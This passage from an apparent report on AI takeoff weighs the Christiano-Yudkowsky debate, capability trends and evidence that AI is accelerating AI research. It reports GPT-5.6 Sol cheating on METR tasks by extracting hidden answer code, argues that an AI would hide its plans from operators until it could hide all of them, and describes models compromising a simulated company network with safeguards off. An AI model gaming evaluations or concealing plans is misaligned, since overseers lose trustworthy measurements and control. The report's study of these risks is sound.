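The same evidence also fits a technology that spreads slowly. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power companies opened the first commercial stations in the early 1880s, but US manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. At first, many factories replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came when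 they gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Companies today may be at a similar early stage, adding AI to jobs and procedures designed for people. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but expect growth to follow only after long delays.

These delays, which people often cite against fast takeoff, are evidence against it only if AGI is also a long way off. If AI takes 40 years to spread and AGI arrives in five, pre-AGI systems will not have had time to change much. For Christiano's alternative to happen, either AGI must be distant or AI must spread much faster than electricity did. Faster adoption is plausible, since AI runs on phones and computers that people already own and can help install itself. But it still has to go through the same testing,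 regulation and reorganisation as other technologies.

AGI may also be further off than recent results suggest. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050. The survey's definition is demanding: a commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet this report's definition of AGI but fail the cost requirement.

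There is good reason to doubt these dates. The experts also predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 (measured by the time a person needs). Their median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The institute noted that, before the survey closed, METR had already measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had done worse.

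*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports another Forecasting Research Institute survey from spring 2026, in which about 80% of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public thought that the world at the end of 2030 would look much like the world of 2026. This forecast is compatible with fast takeoff. If the world stays ordinary until 2030 and AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the prior-impact claim could easily be true. AI's abilities have beaten forecasts while growth has stayed ordinary, so the respondents' poor record on abilities does not show that they are wrong about AI's effects.

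The best way to tell slow adoption from missing abilities is to look at companies that have reorganised around AI. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, these companies should outperform their competitors by a wide margin, and their lead should grow as they learn to use AI better. If current AI lacks important abilities, even the most committed users should see their gains level off, with people still doing the tasks AI can't. The case for a fast takeoff would be stronger if AI research sped up sharply while AI use and measured productivity elsewhere changed little.

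Revenue may provide an answer sooner. An industry that takes in $100 billion a year and grows tenfold annually would take in $10 trillion after two years, almost a third of current US output. AI companies therefore cannot keep up that pace for long without visibly changing the economy. If their growth slows while their models keep improving, people who expect AGI soon will have more reason to believe the prior-impact claim.

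## Judging whether AI's abilities will jump or climb

The prior-impact claim also depends on whether AI's abilities climb gradually or jump. If they climb, systems almost as capable as AGI will exist for some time before it, and people will have a chance to use them. If they jump, people will have no such systems to adopt before AGI, however quickly they take up new technology.

### Christiano's argument for a climb

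Christiano started from the observation that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before they can build the technology itself. So before anyone can build an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will be able to build a slightly less intelligent one.

Someone will also have good reason to build a weaker AI first. Suppose a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half that sum to train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because that AI would have earned enormous profits in the meantime.

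Finally, Christiano thought the slightly worse AI would make the economy grow almost as fast and provide almost as much military power. If so, earlier AIs will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives.

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions come first but denied that this rules out a sudden jump. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he pointed out that physicists had a nuclear reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction only an hour before they had the first one that could. An hour is too short for anyone to use the weaker version. He also argued that similar designs need not have similar abilities. For example, an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability.

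He objected most strongly to the step about usefulness, because usefulness can have a threshold. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not just slower versions of it. Similarly, an AI that can hide only 95% of its plans from its operators has reason not to act until it can hide all of them.

Christiano's argument is more convincing about the economy than about military power. Customers will pay something for a translation or a computer program that is a little worse, so revenue should rise gradually with ability. But a weapon that almost gets through an enemy's defences achieves very little. The argument therefore counts more against the claim of explosive growth than against the claim of a decisive advantage.

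### Humans and chimpanzees

People who expect a jump most often cite human evolution. Human brains are only three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains and work in much the same way, yet chimpanzees have come nowhere near human achievements such as reaching the Moon. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of their effect on the environment. If a small change in brains had such a large effect, a small change in AI might too.

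Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and that skill at technology, science or passing on culture made little difference to that. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those skills could so go unused for millions of years. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects them to adopt such changes as soon as they find them. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post that examines this reply, calls it the "changing selection pressures argument."

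Yudkowsky thought this missed the main lesson. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it added fairly few genes to an ape and got an animal that could master nuclear physics. So some small changes to a mind improve its abilities in many areas at once, and AI developers might come across one.

Both sides can agree that such changes exist. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, another forum discussion, one commenter noted that humans could hardly have evolved without them, and that the disagreement is about whether AI developers would fail to find them. Given how much money is going into the search, a change that researchers can discover by adjusting existing systems probably won't stay hidden for long, but one that requires a different kind of system could.

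*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argued that the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI lacks. The animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Only their genes remain, and those change very slowly. Humans began to pass on what they had learned, so knowledge could build up across generations for the first time. AI developers already keep what their models learn and train new models on the accumulated writing of humanity, so they can't make this gain a second time.

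Pope's explanation is plausible but may be wrong. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that a trait caused the human jump just because modern humans have more of it than other apes do. Chihuahuas are far more harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks that the first chihuahuas appeared because some wolves were unusually harmless. Human evolution shows that a jump in intelligence is possible, but because it is a single case with an uncertain cause, it gives little evidence about how likely a jump is in AI.

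### A missing insight

A jump could also come from one crucial idea, which Christiano called the "secret sauce". He thought technology rarely works this way and that AI had depended on many small improvements. He asked for historical examples, and Yudkowsky offered nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and several AI systems, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players.

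Christiano expected that progress in Go would look much smoother after accounting for spending. DeepMind put a large team onto a problem that mostly lone programmers had worked on, and rapid progress is easier where few people have tried. He predicted that AGI would come from an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research, which would leave fewer easy improvements.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, explained in *Foom & Doom* (2025) how a jump could happen despite all that spending. He doubts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence, and expects it to come from an undiscovered algorithm that learns more like the human brain. People invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy, and with brains that had not evolved for most of those tasks. Byrnes takes this as evidence that general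 intelligence has a fairly simple core. He argues that language models get much of their ability from imitating human writing, so their success does not show that researchers have found that core.

In his scenario, slightly worse versions still come first, but almost nobody cares about them. An early brain-like system would have to learn nearly everything for itself and would look like a curiosity next to a good chatbot. A small amount of further research could then turn this seemingly irrelevant system into a superintelligence. Companies already have enormous data centres, so they would not have to spend years building computers for it.

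The history of language models offers some evidence against Byrnes's view. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design these models use, in 2017, but the public paid little attention until about five years later, after developers had built larger and larger models. Byrnes can reply that the computers for those models did not exist in 2017. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence against his view, since a system that mainly imitates people should struggle to prove what no person has proved. They do not refute it, because a computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually easy for AI to practise. A better test would be whether a small research system can master an unfamiliar subject from very little experience.

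Even if Byrnes is right about the jump, language models might transform the economy before anyone finds his algorithm, which would make the prior-impact claim false.

### Generality and chain reactions

Some people expect an AI's separate skills to "click" together once it is general enough, after which it can work out almost anything. Christiano replied that if generality is so useful, developers will want it as early as possible and will accept a slow or expensive system to get it. The first general AIs should therefore be weak.

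Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true" but thought it would provide little protection. Once a weak general system exists, developers can give it 100 times as much computing power, and the next steps won't necessarily take years.

Language models have so far developed more as Christiano expected. By 2020 they could attempt a very wide range of tasks but did most of them badly. Yudkowsky called this a shallow kind of generality that depends on enormous datasets, and he thinks a deeper kind is still to come. His view is hard to disprove while AI remains worse than people at anything important, but how well AI handles work with little training data would be some evidence for or against it.

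Yudkowsky's other argument for a threshold compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits each split causes, so after *n* rounds the reaction has changed by a factor of *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.999, the reaction falls to less than 0.005% of its original strength after 10,000 rounds. If *k* is 1.001, it becomes about 22,000 times as strong. Yudkowsky expects something similar once an AI's improvements to itself produce enough further improvements.

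The comparison shows that a tiny change can turn decline into growth, but not that the growth must be fast. At a *k* of 1.001, the reaction takes 693 rounds to double. A round in a reactor lasts a small fraction of a second, but if a round of AI research took a week, doubling would take 13 years. A sudden takeoff therefore requires very short rounds or a *k* that quickly rises well above one.

Christiano argued that when AI overtook human researchers, it would be about as productive as they were, so progress at that point would be about as fast as people had been making it. He guessed that AI would then take roughly a year to double its impact. After that, he imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later and again three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into a year, so even this smooth process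 would soon become extremely fast.

He also conceded one way to get a real jump. If people refused to let AI do AI research for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then changed their minds, years of unused potential could take effect at once.

### Jumps in past technologies

To see how often technologies jump, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

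The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a discontinuity substantial if it exceeded 10 years and large if it exceeded 100. They called it robust if the old trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

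Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. Only 12 had one that was both large and robust, and ten events caused all of these. Nuclear weapons, for example, amounted to about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight. But AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

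These counts overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even so, only 1.4% of new data points in an average trend were large, robust discontinuities.

Discontinuities were also more common in trends for a technology's features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people want from it, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. AI Impacts found discontinuities of at least ten years in 13 of the 16 feature trends, but in only two of the six that measured performance more directly. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest to improve things, though six trends are not many. Nuclear weapons fit this view too, since they did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective. They still transformed warfare, so a jump in one feature can matter a great deal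 even when overall performance has improved smoothly.

A threshold of ten years is also too high for AI. If one developer suddenly moved two years ahead of the trend, AI Impacts would not count it as a substantial discontinuity, but the rest of the industry would notice.

### What AI's record shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI tests into one score. This is useful because a single test soon becomes either too hard or too easy to distinguish between models. Epoch AI spelled out the kind of statistical model involved for a related index of mathematical ability:

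Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the AI's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An AI whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Epoch fits all the results together so that it can compare models that took different tests.

On the index's scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, a gain of about 17 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 162 and 166 for OpenAI's later models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. By November 2026, according to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch had revised Astra's score to 169 and given Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. At 17 points a year, the five-point difference between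 them is about three and a half months of progress, while a ten-year discontinuity would take a jump of 170 points.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), but only 25 minutes at 80% reliability. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. When METR first published the trend in 2025, it estimated a doubling time of about seven months.

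This is a fast climb that has sped up. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to earlier results and checked which best predicted later ones. On the three measures where progress sped up (the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. They brought a one-off jump, and after that they improved two to three times as fast as other models.

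Reasoning models are the closest thing in AI's recent record to a secret sauce. They show that one new approach can move the whole trend, which partly supports Yudkowsky and Byrnes. But the jump was modest, and the first reasoning models did not transform the world. Several changes arrived around the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Some curves that keep getting steeper fit the data nearly as well as the two lines, so nobody can tell yet whether progress has settled at a new pace or is still speeding up.

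The evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Epoch found no acceleration on its fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If AI mainly lacks one ability that most jobs require, such as good judgment, gaining it could make AI abruptly more useful, even if the index stays on trend.

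The time horizon is also becoming less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. A November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concludes that AI is quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that measuring those skills is becoming more difficult.

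### A small rise with a sudden result

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published test results showing that outcomes can change abruptly while general ability climbs. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to compromise the network, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

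The test conditions favoured the models. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) explains that AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Eleven successes in a row could also come from a model whose true success rate is only about 76%, but the change from Sol to Astra is far too large to be chance.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by an AI security company, compared the same two models on tests with a wider range of difficulty.

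| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, when Lee compared them | 162 | 166 |
| Irregular's hard security challenges | 17% solved | 39% solved |
| Irregular's hardest security challenges | None solved | None solved |
| Irregular's complete attack scenarios | 27% success | 59% success |
| AISI's Zero Energy network | No successful runs | All 11 completed runs successful |

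Astra's general ability was only four points higher, about three months of progress at the earlier pace. Its cybersecurity ability rose much more, so part of the change in AISI's result reflects a real leap. But Irregular's cybersecurity scores roughly doubled, while AISI's went from complete failure to complete success.

A simple calculation shows why long tasks can behave like this. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete the whole attack only 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it will succeed 52% of the time, and at 99.5%, 85% of the time. Real systems can retry a failed step, so their figures will differ, but steady gains in reliability can still turn almost certain failure into likely success.

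AISI saw an earlier stage of this on an easier network with 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in three of its ten attempts. Counting steps gave some warning that complete attacks were coming, but AISI still misjudged when a model would complete Zero Energy, a test it had designed itself. It had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

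## Estimating how far AI research can speed itself up

Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again in half the time, and so on. Whether this can happen depends on how much progress extra research effort brings and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Economists have a simple model of these two quantities, and in 2026 AI companies released enough data for a first, rough estimate of them.

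### The feedback loop as a model

Software efficiency, written *A*, measures how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, training an equally able model takes half as much computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

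The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on innovation in the 1990s:

Growth rate of *A* = *c* × (research effort)^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. When λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. At lower values, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder improvements get as the easy ones run out, much like Bostrom's recalcitrance.

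While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so effort grows in proportion to *A*:

Growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Suppose λ − β is 0.2. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … ≈ 7.7 times as long as the first. So if the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives infinite efficiency in just under four years.

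| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | Endless doublings, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 115% | 20 | No limit |
| 0 | 100% | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 87% | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last row shows Christiano's illustration. At 0.2, progress accelerates much less. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 35 months instead of the 60 they would take at a constant pace.

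No real series of doublings can go on forever. Some kinds of efficiency have a ceiling. A program that already uses a chip at half its theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Researchers also have to train each new model and wait for the results of experiments, so a doubling can't become arbitrarily short. And λ − β can change along the way, since the remaining ideas may be much harder to find than the early ones.

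AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. Suppose training depends on two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, and then progress stalls until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

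### Computing power for experiments

AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI provides a huge amount of research labour but the number of chips stays the same, most of that labour could go unused while experiments run.

A standard way to model this combines labour *L* and experimental computing *K*:

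Research effort = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other. If both start at 1 and labour then increases a hundredfold while computing stays the same, research effort rises thirtyfold when σ is 2 and tenfold when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and no amount of further labour can take it past 2. When σ is 0, extra labour has no effect.

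Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it with two models, using data from AI companies, and gets opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour can easily replace computing, so the loop could accelerate without more chips. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and its estimate of σ is close to zero.

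Even a moderate value of σ can change the result. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, which gives the difference of 0.2 used above. If σ is 1 and computing is fixed, effort grows only with the square root of *A*, which halves the effect of λ. The difference becomes 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

Better software should also reduce the computing each experiment needs, which would restore some of the acceleration. This helps much less if researchers must test their ideas on models as large as the ones they plan to release, and there is some evidence that they must. By one estimate, software for training models has improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, compared with 1.5-fold at a small scale. If many improvements work only in very large training runs, better algorithms will stop helping once computing stops growing. But the gap could also exist because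 companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for algorithms that would use them well. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones.

Human labour can limit the loop in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, tasks can't easily replace one another, so if only efficiency improves, the tasks left for people soon limit progress. The loop can keep going only if AI becomes able to do more of those tasks.

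### Is the loop strong enough?

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early attempt to put numbers on the whole process. He multiplied software efficiency by physical computing power to get "effective compute", and assumed that AI would take over more tasks, including AI research, as effective compute grew. The model produced the transition of about three years described earlier. Many of its inputs had to be guesses, because AI was doing very little AI research at the time.

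In 2025, Forethought studied what software improvements could do without more chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson found that software progress had not historically been self-sustaining, because keeping up the pace took ever more research effort. It could become self-sustaining only if AI provided that effort. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated that such a process would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into the same time.

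The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include his METR colleague Parker Whitfill, first came out in July 2026. It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Their condition is that the strength of the loop exceeds one:

Loop strength = (λ/β) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better software)

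The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of λ/β. Each has roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, so the index rises about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

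The economists found almost no direct evidence on that productivity gain, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and the economists think "four times" is probably too high, which would make the true figure even lower.

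The result is less secure than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests. Another estimate that they cite puts software progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. An original calculation shows what happens if only the rate of software progress and the productivity gain change:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Gain in research effort over the 16 points | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
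| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

The last row exceeds the threshold, but research effort may also have more than tripled while software improved tenfold, which would lower the figure. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham called their calibration "very loose". They listed several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but found none of them overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

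### How much AI helps researchers

The productivity gain is the most uncertain number in the table, and people are bad at judging their own gains. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers' median answers were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. The gap makes sense because people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI slowed experienced programmers down.

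A claim of fourfold productivity can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test. AI provides a fourfold speed-up if the company would be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up and having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

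Records of finished work avoid the problem of self-reports but have others. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents made researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumes that the code is no wordier than before and that each line is as valuable. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

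Elsewhere in the software industry, slower code review offsets some of the time that AI saves in writing code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 companies and compared companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. People wrote code faster with AI agents, but reviewers then took longer, wrote more comments and sent more of the code back. AI research also depends on code review, as well as on experiments and judgment about what to try.

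AI models' judgment may also be improving. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). It measured Anthropic's rate of progress directly instead of adding up the benefits to individual employees.

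According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the test results covered unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to internal systems. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its AI for free.

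METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Reasoning models had already arrived by the later part of that period, so they can't easily explain the whole speedup.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only statistical uncertainty, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

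The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case their scores could be misleading. METR did not determine which explanation is right.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

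Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. METR did say which kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

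Anthropic's early-warning threshold is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the speed-up just below two and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but still described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

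The assessment is also evidence against the most extreme form of the experiment bottleneck. If σ were zero and computing for experiments had grown only at its usual rate, AI labour could not have made research any faster. The assessment doesn't rule out a limit that takes effect a little later. At a σ of 0.5, for example, effort can nearly double before extra labour stops helping.

### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

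OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company did not expect overall progress to increase by as much.

The evidence justified caution. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that available computing had also grown substantially, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a small part of the agents' work.

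A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 of AI a day.

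We can compare these figures with METR's by calculating an upper limit on the speedup. Suppose AI takes over 46% of a researcher's work and the rest takes as long as before. Even if AI does its share instantly, the researcher finishes at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as much. To become ten times as productive, researchers would have to hand over 90% of their work. The calculation treats a share of tasks as if it were a share of hours, and it ignores how researchers change their plans to suit what AI does well. Still, it shows why AI can complete an impressive number of tasks without speeding up the whole process nearly as much.

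### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts, drew a more dramatic conclusion from it. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress means speeding up researchers by far more than twofold.

AI progress comes from training on more chips as well as from better software. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures. Software research itself depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up must keep growing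 just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guessed that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

If each small improvement in AI makes researchers much faster, progress could compound very quickly. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A separate calculation, made for this report, shows how much depends on the rate of compounding. Suppose that progress is now twice as fast as before, and that the pace doubles with each additional year's worth of progress at the old rate. Ten years' worth of progress then takes less than nine months. It takes 17 months if each doubling requires two years' worth of progress, and five years if the pace stays at twice the old rate.

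The tenfold estimate depends heavily on METR's central figure. If the true speed-up is 1.4, Cotra's steps imply that software is improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and that labour has sped up only about threefold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The staff's report of a 12-fold speed-up agrees with the tenfold estimate, but self-reports have been unreliable before.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because companies are still adding staff and chips. In the model above, if these outside inputs grow steadily and the loop strength *s* is below one, software progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it would be without the loop. If *s* is 0.5, the pace doubles but rises no further. METR's result is therefore consistent with both a strong but limited boost and the early stage of an explosion.

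### Naam's objections and the replies to them

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a few weeks before METR published. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects progress to remain extremely fast, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

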